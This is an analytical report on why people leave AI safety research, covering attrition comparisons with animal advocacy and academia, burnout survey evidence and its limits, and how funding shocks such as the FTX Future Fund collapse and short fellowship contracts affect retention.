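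When Faunalytics asked why people had left a role, 40% named problems with leadership, 35% a better opportunity, 27% no longer wanting to do that type of advocacy, and 21% burnout. Most people who had left the movement altogether said they had done so for the same reasons they left their last role. A bad manager can therefore drive an advocate out of the movement, not just out of one organisation. Similarly, Kwiek and Szymula cite American research in which women who left academia blamed the workplace climate more often than work-life balance.

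Paid advocates in the Faunalytics survey were more likely than volunteers to say they might leave the movement, and they reported more burnout. This is surprising, given that the speakers at effective altruism's 2014 retreat were the group most likely to stay. Selection may explain some of the difference between paid advocates and volunteers, because volunteers who were losing interest had little reason to fill in a survey. Paid work lets people advocate full-time, but it also exposes them to heavy workloads and poor management, and more than a third of paid advocates were unhappy with their pay. The paid advocates most likely to want to stay were those who found their workload reasonable and felt that their skills and values suited their organisation. Among volunteers, the best predictors of wanting to stay were satisfaction with leadership, a sense of belonging with other advocates and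 not having experienced harassment.

*Nonprofit employees survey data suggests high staff turnover ahead* reports that seven in ten non-profit employees were thinking of leaving. The figure comes from the Social Impact Staff Retention project, a survey launched in 2023 by people working in non-profits. Because the survey asked about intentions, it's unlikely that anything like that many left.

There is less evidence that lasting organisations keep people involved. Heather Booth, a Freedom Summer volunteer, later founded the Midwest Academy, a training school for organisers, which gave other activists somewhere to learn and meet. But her career is weak evidence about the typical volunteer. Among the animal advocates, most people who left an organisation found another place in the movement, so having several employers to choose from may matter more than having one that lasts.

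### How far AI safety resembles these groups

Temporary posts are common in both science and AI safety, and people in them have to decide every year or two whether to look for another. *Science's temporary workforce* (Paterlini, 2026) describes how Italy used pandemic recovery money to create thousands of research positions, whose holders now face the end of their contracts at around the same time. Because AI safety depends on grants, many of its workers could similarly lose their funding at once.

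Almost half of the animal advocates were under 35, and attrition among the scientists was highest early in their careers, as they finished doctorates and looked for permanent jobs. AI safety researchers are mostly young too and will face the same choices. They probably share the advocates' moral motivation as well. That motivation may explain why so many advocates changed organisation without giving up the cause, but it didn't stop them from leaving bad managers.

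People in AI safety can earn much more outside the field than animal advocates can. Advocates often thought they could earn more elsewhere, but few can have had offers like those AI companies make to machine-learning researchers. Robotics is the closest comparison. It had the highest dropout of the three fields that Milojević and colleagues studied, and AdjunctNation's *New Study* links this to careers in the private sector. *Distribution and retention trends of physician-scientists in Japan* found that doctors who did research had low retention compared with other physicians, and some probably returned to treating patients. A well-paid profession to return to makes leaving easier. Dropout rates for science as a whole may therefore be too low for AI safety, unless many of the company jobs are themselves safety research.

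Rapid growth could raise or lower the rate at which people leave. Astronomy has grown by 4.3% a year since 1975, compared with an estimated 25% for AI safety. Fast growth creates senior jobs for junior researchers to move into, so a larger share of them could stay than in academia. But if fellowships grow faster than the number of jobs, AI safety will have the same surplus of trained people that shortened careers in science. Knödlseder also uses growth to explain why half of astronomy's authors have been publishing for seven years or less. By the formula in the previous section, however, growth of 4.3% a year would give a median of about 16 years if nobody left, so a median of seven also requires about 5.7% to leave each year.

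The shape of the survival curve matters less if the time left for human safety research is short. Over twelve years, the time until Ord's 2026 median, publishing careers in the 2000 cohort averaged 8.2 years, compared with 8.1 under the constant exit rate of 7.1% a year. The two curves diverge mainly after that, so for people already established in the field, assuming a constant rate makes almost no difference to a planner who expects about twelve years of human safety research. The level of the rate matters much more. At the 13.9% a year implied by Milojević and colleagues' most recent half-life, the average falls to 5.8 years.

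## Burnout: how common it is and what it costs

Burnout reduces research capacity because people produce less while they stay and become more likely to leave. A measured attrition rate already includes the extra departures but not the lower output of people who are still working.

### What burnout is

The term "burnout" comes from Graham Greene's novel *A Burnt-Out Case*, about an architect who no longer finds meaning in his profession or pleasure in life. According to *Burnout*, a review of the theory and its measurement, the psychologist Herbert Freudenberger then applied it to volunteers at a care centre who had gradually lost their energy and motivation. Some became aggressive towards the people they were there to help. These volunteers' motives resemble those of AI safety recruits more than most employees' motives do.

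The standard account of burnout comes from the social psychologist Christina Maslach, who treated it as a response to chronic stress at work. *The Relationship Between Burnout, Depression, and Anxiety* describes its three dimensions: exhaustion, which is lasting fatigue; cynicism, a loss of belief in the value of the work; and inefficacy, doubt about one's ability to do it. A safety researcher with all three might struggle to concentrate, come to think that the field's papers change nothing, and suspect that their own are worse than most.

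The job demands–resources model is a common explanation of how people burn out. *Work Demands, Burnout, and Withdrawal Behaviors Among Healthcare Workers* (Jorquera-Gutiérrez, Durán-Lara and Moyano-Díaz, 2026) uses it to interpret studies of hospital and clinic staff. Demands, such as having too many tasks or having to concentrate intensely, require sustained effort, which strains people physically and psychologically. Resources, such as control over one's work and support from colleagues, help people cope. Two researchers with the same workload may therefore fare quite differently if only one has a helpful manager.

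Psychologists disagree about what counts as burnout. *Leaders' achievement goals predict employee burnout* describes a continuing debate over whether the definition should include inefficacy, because it behaves differently from exhaustion and cynicism. Bianchi, Verkuilen and colleagues (2021) ask in *Is Burnout a Depressive Condition?* whether burnout is distinct from depression. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes burnout, but not as a medical condition.

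Reported rates of burnout vary widely. *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* puts the share of working people with burnout at 4% to 7%. Jorquera-Gutiérrez and colleagues cite a study of 43,026 American health workers in which 49.9% reported it. This difference of seven to twelve times probably owes more to how strictly researchers defined burnout than to the stress of health care work.

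### A survey of several causes

The best-known recent figures on burnout in AI safety come from a survey that also covered other fields. Spencer Greenberg, the founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, discussed his team's survey on the psychological difficulties of people's work in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said the sample was about 80 people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and further causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out partway. The percentages combine all the causes, though readers have since quoted them as if they described AI safety alone.

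Of those who answered, 59% reported burnout, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 60% felt like impostors and 56% felt guilty. The median respondent reported six of the listed problems. Fifty-two percent said these problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

With 80 respondents, the burnout figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way from chance alone. If half of them worked in AI safety and had the same burnout rate as the rest, the margin for that half would be about 15 points. Respondents also chose to take part, which could make the figure too high, because people who are struggling have more reason to answer a survey about struggling. It could also be too low, because people who had already burned out and left were probably not asked.

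Respondents to this survey decided for themselves what counted as burnout. Greenberg said it could be a loss of motivation or feeling too stressed to function. The team also used questionnaires for generalised anxiety and major depression, and very few people appeared to have either disorder. If burnout is close to depression, as Bianchi and colleagues suspect, most of the 59% must have meant something milder. Some may have burned out years earlier and recovered.

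The scale for rating how hard the work had been on respondents started at no difficulty, so they couldn't report that it had improved their mental health. Some complained about this, and a couple wrote that starting work on the problem had relieved their hopelessness. The survey can therefore measure how many people the work harms but not its average effect. Someone who was more anxious before joining the field than after might still have ticked "anxiety".

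Rodriguez also spoke to therapists who treat people working on existential risk. They said burnout becomes more common the longer people do this work, often through a cycle of working intensely, neglecting their own needs and then crashing. In ordinary jobs, the leaving rate falls steadily over time as poorly matched people leave and well-matched people stay. If the therapists are right, it may fall less steadily in existential risk work, because a growing risk of burnout would offset some of this effect. Most of Greenberg's respondents had worked in their field for less than ten years, so the survey provides little evidence about what happens later.

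A smaller survey did focus on AI safety, but only 17 of its 37 respondents worked in the field, and the other 20 hoped to. The organiser based the questionnaire on interviews of about an hour each with 35 people in Australia and New Zealand. Of the 36 respondents who answered a question about loneliness, 14 (39%) felt lonely or disconnected often or always while pursuing their career, and another 12 sometimes did. About 83% at least sometimes had feelings such as self-doubt or fear of failure.

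The questionnaire had no question about burnout, and its results may reflect the difficulty of finding work more than the experience of working in the field. Respondents rated the shortage of well-paid local jobs as their biggest obstacle, at 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 5, followed by a lack of mentors at 3.0. People in London or San Francisco would presumably answer differently.

### Lost output among people who stay

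Evidence from ordinary jobs suggests that burnout matters about as much for performance as for turnover. *Born to burnout* (Swider and Zimmerman, 2010), a meta-analysis, found that the three dimensions of burnout together had a correlation of 0.36 with job performance, 0.33 with turnover and 0.23 with absence. Squaring these correlations shows that burnout can statistically account for 13% of the differences between people in performance, 11% in turnover and 5% in absence. Other factors account for most of the differences in how productive employees are and how likely they are to quit.

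Part of the correlation may also reflect personality. Swider and Zimmerman found that five broad personality traits had a combined correlation of 0.57 with exhaustion, enough to account for about a third of the variation in exhaustion. Some people would probably be exhausted in any demanding job, so reducing their workload would recover only part of their lost output.

Another meta-analysis, covering 45 studies, found weaker links with performance: −0.17 for exhaustion, −0.16 for cynicism and −0.23 for inefficacy. The inefficacy figure may be the least trustworthy, because many studies rely on people's ratings of their own performance, and people who doubt their ability tend to rate their performance poorly. Bianchi and colleagues cite an earlier review in which exhaustion was the only dimension of burnout conclusively linked to worse performance on objective measures.

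*Emotional exhaustion as a predictor of job performance and voluntary turnover* (1998) reports a one-year study of 52 social welfare workers, in which exhaustion predicted both worse performance and resignation but was unrelated to job satisfaction. With so few people, the study could have missed a real link to satisfaction. But if there is none, managers who ask staff only whether they like their jobs will miss some of those most likely to leave.

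In August 2026, a member of the AI safety community asked an AI model, Claude Fable 5, to estimate how much productivity the field was losing to mental health problems. The model's back-of-envelope estimate was 6% to 7% of total output, with an 80% interval of about 3% to 13%. The person had only skimmed the model's report, but found the conclusion reasonable and guessed that the true loss was larger. They published the estimate alongside Greenberg's results and assumed, without checking, that people in AI safety were at least as badly affected as the other respondents.

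No study has measured the output of AI safety researchers with and without these problems, so any estimate of the loss depends on two guesses: how many people are affected, and how much output each of them loses. For the first, Greenberg's survey found that 52% reported at least moderate harm. If they account for the whole loss, a total of 6.5% means that each of them loses 12.5% of their output, or five hours of a 40-hour week. The interval corresponds to a range from a little over two hours to ten. Five hours seems plausible for someone who sleeps badly and can't stop checking the news, but no available evidence rules out two hours or ten.

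The correlations allow a rough check of the AI model's figure of a 6.5% loss in output. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation of output between researchers is half of the average. With a correlation of −0.17, someone one standard deviation more exhausted than their colleagues would produce 8.5% less. For the field to lose 6.5%, it would have to be about three quarters of a standard deviation more exhausted than in healthy conditions, which would be a large difference. But if output varies twice as much, which is possible because a few people produce so much of it, half that difference would be enough. The model's figure is therefore believable in size, though this check can't show whether the loss is closer to 3% or 13%.

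In a field of 1,100 full-time staff, the narrower count given earlier, a 6.5% loss is equivalent to losing about 70 people. If the share of people affected stays the same, this loss doesn't compound the way a yearly leaving rate does.

### From wanting to leave to leaving

Among Greenberg's respondents, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. In other professions, far fewer people leave than report similar intentions. *Well-Being Parameters and Intention to Leave Current Institution Among Academic Physicians* found that about a third of 18,719 doctors had at least a moderate intention to leave their institution within two years. It also cites an estimate that 6% to 7% of doctors leave their practice each year, or 12% to 14% over two years.

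In 2013, 133 doctors at Stanford said they intended to leave within two years, and 333 said they didn't. By 2015, 24.8% of the first group and 7.8% of the second had left, according to *Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout and associated financial burden*. These figures are equivalent to constant yearly rates of 14.3% and 4.1%. Doctors who intended to leave were more than three times as likely to do so, but about three quarters of them were still there in 2015. Of the 59 doctors in the two groups who left, 26 had said they didn't intend to.

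Much larger reviews also find that intentions to quit predict departures imperfectly. *Positive Affect Predicts Turnover Intention Mediated by Online Work Engagement* reports that earlier meta-analyses put the correlation between intending to leave and leaving at 0.31 to 0.52. Wong and Cheng (2020), in *The Turnover Intention–Behaviour Link*, pooled 152 samples with 216,093 employees from 18 countries and found that the strength of the link varied a great deal. They explain that stating an intention has no consequences, so people may not think hard about what they would lose by leaving until they have to decide. A safety researcher might tell a survey that they're thinking of quitting, then realise when they are about to resign how few other jobs they would find worthwhile.

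Wong and Cheng also found that the link was stronger in more individualistic countries and in countries where people more readily accept inequalities of power. The United States and Britain, where many AI safety organisations are based, are highly individualistic but less accepting of such inequalities, so these findings don't clearly indicate whether the link would be stronger or weaker in AI safety.

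If 45% of AI safety staff left their employers at the same rate as the Stanford doctors who intended to leave, and the rest left at the same rate as the doctors who didn't, about 15% would leave within two years, or 8.4% a year. The real rate may well be lower, because having considered cutting back is much weaker than intending to leave. Many of those who left would also take another job in the field. In a 2022 survey of more than 500 doctors, 43% had changed jobs in the previous two years, but only 3% had left medicine for a non-clinical career.

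How many departures does burnout itself cause? At Stanford, doctors with burnout had nearly five times the odds of intending to leave, after adjustment for their working hours, depression, anxiety and other factors. The review *Hospital doctor turnover and retention* summarises the result for actual departures: doctors with burnout were more than twice as likely to leave. If burnout exactly doubles the leaving rate, and a share p of the workforce has it, the proportion of departures that would not otherwise have happened is

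p / (1 + p).

With Greenberg's prevalence of 59%, burnout would account for 37% of departures. With the 4% to 7% given for the working population, it would account for about 4% to 7%. If 5.2% of people leave each year, eliminating burnout would cut that rate to 3.3% in the first case and barely change it in the second. The lower estimate may be too low for AI safety, but the higher one is probably too high, because it combines a prevalence based on a loose definition of burnout with an effect measured using a stricter one. People's own explanations suggest a share in between. In Faunalytics' survey of animal advocates, 21% of those who had left a role named burnout as a reason, far fewer than named problems with leadership.

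The doubling may also overstate how much burnout causes people to leave. Someone who has already decided to leave may become cynical about the job as a result. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses* reports a correlation of 0.48 between burnout and the intention to leave, but the data could not show which came first. Jorquera-Gutiérrez and colleagues had hoped to combine evidence on such questions from 34 studies of health workers, but only five were similar enough to pool, and those measured the intention to leave, not actual departures.

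### Is it the stakes or the job?

Some people attribute this strain to the subject itself. *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to ai safety*, by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, describes patterns that seem particular to them, partly because many believe they may be working on the most important problem there is. Someone trying to prevent human extinction can always justify working longer. One of Greenberg's respondents said that "no amount of work registers as enough". *knowing too much alone* compares AI safety workers to climate scientists, whose distress grew as the evidence accumulated while few people around them knew how to respond. Its author acknowledged arguing by analogy and knew of no study of AI safety workers.

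The commentator zsolt kelly bene doubts that AI safety is a special case. bene argues that people in the field have a motive to believe that their distress comes from the importance of their work, because this is more flattering than believing that AI safety has reproduced the conditions of early academic careers, with their long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertainty about the next job. To support this, bene compared Greenberg's results with surveys of PhD students and postdocs, which an AI model had found.

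| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics | Academic sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off | 68% | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns | 6,320 PhD students |
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% had them frequently | 302 Australian PhD students |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder | 7,600 postdocs |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression | PhD students, several studies pooled |
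| Thoughts of leaving | 45% | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health | 7,600 postdocs |

Almost every row of the table compares two different things, even though the numbers look alike. People can rank work–life balance among their top concerns without having trouble with it. Symptoms of an anxiety disorder are more serious than worry about work, and by that stricter standard the academics may well be worse off, since Greenberg found very few people with a likely disorder. A separate meta-analysis of PhD students, which bene also cites, found clinically significant anxiety in 17%, less than half the figure for postdocs. In the last row, the academics had considered leaving for one specific reason, whereas Greenberg's figure includes people who had thought only about cutting back. Still, the table makes it hard to argue that AI safety is unusually harmful. The health workers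 support the same conclusion, since half of them reported burnout, which is within the margin of error of Greenberg's 59%.

A reply to bene argued that academia is notorious for poor pay and a surplus of PhDs, while AI safety has plenty of money, so if distress is equally common in both, AI safety must have some other source of distress. This would be a good argument if safety jobs were secure, but bene answered that many of them are short fellowships or depend on temporary grants. Job insecurity could therefore explain the similar levels of distress, although there may be other causes too.

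Both explanations can be true of the same person. Rodriguez had believed that wanting to work harder came only from a desire to do good, but on reflection also noticed wanting admiration and a manager's approval. Greenberg thought that communities that value impact can push people to compete over who works hardest, past the point where anyone admires it.

Another objection is that the belief in high stakes, which causes much of the strain, also causes much of the effort. People change careers and work long hours because they think the danger is great and few others are working on it. If the most worried researchers are also the most motivated, comparing strained researchers with relaxed ones will understate the damage, because the strained ones would have produced more than their colleagues had they been well. But because the worry also motivates people, the field can't recover the whole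 6% to 7% of lost output simply by making them care less. Greenberg replies that people can stay motivated without fear and guilt. He concedes that guilt often works, but says it also harms people psychologically, which may make them less productive in the long run.

Greenberg's data might help separate these explanations. Animal welfare workers face suffering on an enormous scale but have no reason to fear dying from the problem they work on. If they burn out as often as AI safety researchers, fear of extinction is unlikely to be the main cause of the researchers' burnout. It would be better to compare safety researchers who have permanent jobs with those who live from grant to grant, because both groups share beliefs about AI but have very different working conditions.

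### What might help

Proposals for reducing the strain include a list of therapists who understand AI safety, peer support groups, training for managers and a culture that no longer treats overwork as a virtue. Greenberg recommends choosing a few trusted sources of AI news and ignoring the rest, arguing that stressful stories usually remind readers of dangers they already knew about. No one making these proposals cites a controlled trial among AI safety workers.

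The most specific claim comes from Rethink Wellbeing, which runs peer-led courses based on cognitive behavioural therapy. It says its programme could increase participants' productivity by four to eight hours a week. This is its own figure, from earlier groups of effective altruists and other ambitious altruists, and it mentions no comparison group. People tend to sign up for help when they feel at their worst, so many would have improved without the programme. The claimed gain is also large. If the average affected person loses five hours a week, as estimated above, it would recover most of that loss or exceed it.

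Support may not reach many people even if it works. One directory for effective altruists lists 80 coaches and therapists, but a coach who began practising nearly five years ago reported only about a dozen inquiries from the community outside conferences. Rethink Wellbeing also describes finding participants as its main difficulty, although its courses are free to them. *Coaching leaders toward favorable trajectories of burnout and engagement* notes that the most severe cases often need a long recovery, so waiting may be harmful.

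Changing the job may do more than treating the person. *I'm too old for this!* followed employees of several companies for two years and found that those who could better predict their work for the coming month were less likely to have left (odds ratio 0.78), while those with heavier workloads were only slightly more likely to have left (1.15). The study was observational and counted layoffs as well as resignations. Even so, an AI safety organisation might keep more of its staff by giving them stable plans than by cutting their hours.

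A trial could fairly easily test effects on output. If Rethink Wellbeing had more applicants than places, it could choose participants at random and measure all applicants' productive hours a few months later. Assuming a standard deviation of ten hours a week between people, a trial of about 125 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five hours. Effects on retention are much harder to test. Detecting even a halving of the leaving rate, from 8% to 4% over a year, would take about 1,100 people, which is the narrower count of everyone in the field.

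## Funding shocks and short-term contracts

Some people stop working on AI safety because nobody will pay them to continue, even though they are good at the work and want to stay. Many of them rely on grants or fellowships that last only months, so they often face this risk. Occasionally a large funder fails, and many people face it at once.

### From a lost grant to a lost researcher

A researcher whose grant ends will usually live on savings while applying for new funding. If the savings run out first, they have to take a stopgap job. EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants, warns that applicants who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job with less impact. Researchers in stopgap jobs fall behind in a fast-moving subject and lose touch with people who might have told them about openings. They may also find they like a steady salary, and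 some never return to safety research.

The number of researchers the field loses depends heavily on how long their savings last. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher has a 10% chance of finding new funding each month, and that half of those who take a stopgap job eventually return. If savings last m months, a share of 0.9^m will still be without funding when the money runs out, and half of that share will never return. The last column of the table shows the results if scarcer funding lowers the monthly chance to 5%.

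| Savings last | Lost to the field, 10% chance a month | Lost to the field, 5% chance a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 36% | 43% |
| 6 months | 27% | 37% |
| 12 months | 14% | 27% |

Halving the chance of finding funding does about as much damage as halving everyone's savings. Three months is also short compared with the time it takes to get hired. One senior professional who applied to manage a small AI safety team went through eight hiring stages over eight months.

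Output can fall before anyone leaves. MATS found that alumni who lacked funding, collaborators or a clear plan typically felt stuck and didn't do their best work.

### The collapse of FTX's Future Fund

The main example of a funding shock is the November 2022 bankruptcy of FTX, whose founder had held about half of effective altruism's money. FTX's charitable Future Fund had launched that February with the aim of spending between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. The fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned as FTX failed and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

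*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the FTX fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million by June 2022. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million in total. At $100,000 a year for a researcher's pay and costs, $20 million would support 200 years of work. But some of the money had presumably arrived before the collapse, and *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists*, in Science, reported at the time that it was unclear how much.

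The New York Times counted more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* notes that $500 million of this went to Anthropic. That leaves about $30 million for the others, or a little over $400,000 each on average.

Of the Future Fund's 262 grants, 221 were for less than $500,000. These made up only about a sixth of the money, so the number of people affected was large relative to the sum. One grantee told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That number may be too high, since the fund had made only 119 grants of under $50,000 by June, though it made more grants after that.

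Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The fund had promised him $158,000, enough for nearly three years of fees and living costs, but had paid none of it by November. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source. He couldn't find one, so he asked the college to hold his place for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February, less than twelve weeks after the bankruptcy. He could still have gone back at that point, although Howcroft describes him as having dropped out. His is a single case, which a journalist chose because the collapse had hurt him, so it can't show how often grantees left.

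Under American bankruptcy law, a court could order people who had already received their grants to return payments made within 90 days of the filing. FTX's administrators had two years to make such claims. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen people with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, and that many were going to wait and see. A grantee in that position may have the money for a year of research but be afraid to spend it.

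Other funders helped, but they also became more cautious. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, temporarily paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it promised to honour its existing grants and keep considering urgent requests. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* then opened a special call for people who had lost FTX money. Open Philanthropy announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023, the day before Kettnaker's deadline.

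Through that special call, Open Philanthropy gave individuals $753,162 to support career changes, and it made separate grants to organisations. At Kettnaker's costs, the money for individuals would pay for about 13 years of PhD study, or three months of support for each of about 54 people. It probably helped recipients a great deal, but it was far less than the Future Fund had been spending.

The shock also reached people who had never applied to FTX. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had made small grants to individuals and new projects since 2017, raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less money was available. The LTFF (2023) calculated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022, assuming that its ratings were consistent. These were the grants it had rated lowest, so by its own estimate they accounted for less than 28% of the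 total value. The Future Fund's failure, by contrast, cut off strong and weak projects alike.

No one seems to have systematically followed up the Future Fund's grantees. Such a study would be quite feasible, because the fund chose some people early enough to pay them in full and left others waiting. Since the same fund selected both groups, comparing their careers a few years later would give a reasonable estimate of how many researchers the field loses when grants go unpaid.

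### How many funders are there?

A researcher who loses one grant can apply to other funders, but those funders may depend on the same source of money. In spring 2024, MATS fellows needed outside funding to continue into the program's extension, and it generally came from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had also provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. If it had withdrawn, fellows would have lost one of their two main funders, and the other would have lost perhaps half its money.

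The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, which agreed to help by giving two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. Two thirds of the matched money would therefore still come from Open Philanthropy. The LTFF's reserves were also low. At the start of July 2023 it held about $993,000, roughly what it had been spending each month that spring.

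Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still pays for much of what keeps people in the field. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* lists technical research, governance work and the training of new researchers among the things it funds. A note on Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* explains the change of name.

The LTFF announced in August 2026 that it was closing. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the managers had decided to step back, partly because they thought they could do more good in other jobs. Grants to individuals and other unusual recipients had also created legal work and risk for the charity that hosted the fund. Lack of money was not the reason, and the managers did not expect a shortage. They described other funders as keen to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

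The managers planned to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining balance themselves, mostly through the first round of a new scheme called Lightcone Commons. That round was expected to give out $15 million to $25 million from several donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, with further rounds planned about every three months. The rest would go as a seed grant to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team. EA Funds puts the seed grant at about $1 million, which implies that the LTFF had around $4 million left.

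Over its lifetime, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. At that average, its successor could make about 23 grants before having to raise more money. The successor accepts applications from individuals at any time and will rarely give more than $300,000, but EA Funds says replies will be slower than it wants during the first few months. A researcher whose savings are running out could therefore leave the field during a handover even when there is plenty of money overall. The LTFF reduced this risk by passing almost all its applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' consent.

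Small donors have also had to find new places to give. Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can had evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund but won't apply that evaluation to the Transformative AI Fund, because the team is new and the scope has changed.

EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Relying on thousands of donors would be safer than relying on one, but many of them would hold shares in the same few companies. If those shares fell by half, those donors would all have less to give at the same time. FTX's money was similarly tied to the value of one business.

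Government institutes offer jobs that don't depend on philanthropy, but each of them also relies on a single funder. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, wrote in 2026 that political support for the UK's AI Security Institute had weakened, and that what took years to build "could be dismantled quickly". This was a warning about possible cuts, and Founders Pledge had some reason to stress the danger because it was also arguing for spending on the field's political capacity.

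### Moving from one short post to the next

Many people in AI safety have to seek new funding within months, even when no funder is in trouble. Pivotal Research ran a nine-week fellowship in summer 2026, with extensions of up to six months for strong projects. OpenAI (2026) advertised a safety fellowship of just under five months, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. MATS's autumn programme ran for ten weeks from 28 September.

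Applications for the autumn MATS programme closed on 7 June, and Pivotal's fellowship ran from 29 June to 28 August. Anyone who wanted to go straight from Pivotal to MATS had to apply to MATS three weeks before starting at Pivotal.

Extensions make a MATS fellowship less precarious. About 75% of fellows go on to an extension of 6 to 12 months, and a more recent MATS advertisement put the share at over 80%, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. MATS estimates that extensions make up about 60% of the time its fellows spend with it, which is consistent with the 75% figure if most extensions last six months. MATS's *Autumn 2026* reports that roughly 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one, so a fellow can't count on it.

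MATS now pays for the extensions itself, so fellows no longer have to look for an outside grant, as they did in 2024. But if MATS lost a major donor, it might have to end many fellows' stipends at the same time.

MATS's follow-up of its 2024 extension is one of the few sources on what happens to fellows afterwards. Only 18 of the 36 fellows answered, and three of them (17%) were unemployed about five months after the extension ended. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 41% because of sampling error alone. Depending on the status of the 18 who didn't answer, between 3 and 21 of the 36 could have been out of work.

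Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were studying for PhDs. MATS's figures for how many worked at established organisations are inconsistent, but the number was at most about three. If all six independent researchers were among the eleven people working full-time on AI safety, more than half of the people a survey would count as successfully placed had no employer. Most fellows considering independent research had worried about its stability before the extension ended, and at least one wondered whether rejoining MATS was the best realistic option.

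MATS's 2025 alumni survey suggests that outside funding was very important to earlier fellows. Among respondents whose most recent MATS round was the fourth, fifth or sixth, 33 of 43 had received funding after MATS, compared with 16 of 63 from the seventh and eighth. Earlier alumni have had longer to win grants, and later alumni needed them less if MATS paid for their extension. The survey's response rate was low, so the exact shares are unreliable.

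Of the 647 fellowship alumni in Clay's data, 72 (11.1%) later did a different fellowship and 80 (12.4%) had done one before. The share who did another one later was 20% for ERA, 10% for GovAI and 7% for MATS. Clay was surprised that over a tenth repeated this stage, because these programmes were meant to lead to a job. A reader replied that some people need six months of training and support instead of three. Both could be right, as the data don't show whether someone chose a second fellowship or couldn't find a job.

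The number of fellowship places suggests that many fellows can't find jobs in AI safety. Around 20 research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. On the narrow count of its staff, the field needs only the 340 to 450 recruits a year calculated earlier, at most a quarter of the fellows. If the true field is three times as large and grows as fast, it needs 1,000 to 1,400, still well below the number of places. The surplus is smaller than these figures suggest because some fellows do more than one programme or return to a degree. However, MATS attributes its alumni's unemployment partly to a gap between the number of safety positions and the number of interested researchers.

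A researcher can be "still in the field" at every follow-up without ever holding a job for a year. For example, someone might finish a fellowship in August, have an extension until February, live on savings until May and then win a six-month grant. Surveys in January and July would both record them as doing AI safety research, but not the three months without pay, the time spent on applications, or the grant's November end date.

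People on short contracts must also nearly always find their next post to stay in the field for long. Suppose people leave only when they fail to find one. The table shows what share of their job searches would have to succeed to produce the two leaving rates used throughout this report for effective altruism.

| Length of each post | Success needed for 5.2% leaving a year | Success needed for 13.9% leaving a year |
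|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 97.4% | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 94.9% | 87.0% |
| 3 years | 85.6% | 65.9% |

If an 80% chance of continuing applied to every six-month post, only 41% of people would remain after two years. Actual losses are smaller, because someone who misses an extension may get a job or another fellowship. But a field made up of six-month posts can keep most of its good people for a decade only if it rejects very few of them at each stage. With three-year posts, it could reject one in seven each time and still match the lower leaving rate.

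### Why a shock differs from steady attrition

Two hypothetical fields each start with 1,000 people and recruit no one. In the first, a funder withdraws every five years and 20% of the staff lose their jobs at once. In the second, people leave steadily at 4.4% a year. Both fields have about 800 people after the first five years, so an average leaving rate doesn't show whether people left all at once or gradually.

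The shock disrupts fewer teams than steady departures do, but it destroys the ones it hits. If the steady departures are random, about 66 teams still have all five members, 134 have lost at least one, and almost certainly none has lost everyone. If the funder had supported 40 teams, those 40 are gone and the other 160 are untouched. When one person leaves a team of five, the other four know which experiments failed and can train a replacement, but if all five leave, a new team may have to start again from published papers.

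Finding new work is also harder when many people lose their jobs at once. Suppose other employers can hire ten displaced researchers a month. Steady attrition produces about four leavers a month, so those who want to stay in the field can quickly find another job. After the shock, 200 people apply at the same time, and hiring them all takes 20 months. The average wait is about ten months, longer than many people's savings would last. It would be even longer if other funders paused or raised their standards, as they did after FTX collapsed.

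In ordinary times, poorly matched people tend to leave first, which limits the damage from attrition. A funder's bankruptcy instead removes whoever depended on that funder, including people who might have stayed for thirty years. These people are more likely to want to return than those who left because they lost interest, so a quick offer of money should recover more of them.

Retention data can easily miss funding shocks. If the chance of a shock is 20% each year, a study that follows fellows for three years has a 51% chance of seeing none. The leaving rate it reports could be accurate for those three years and still be too low for planning. Adding a loss of 20% every five years to a steady leaving rate of 5.2% would raise the total rate to 9.7% a year if nobody returned, or to 7.3% if half did. Nobody knows how often such shocks will happen, since the field has been through only one as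 large as the collapse of FTX.

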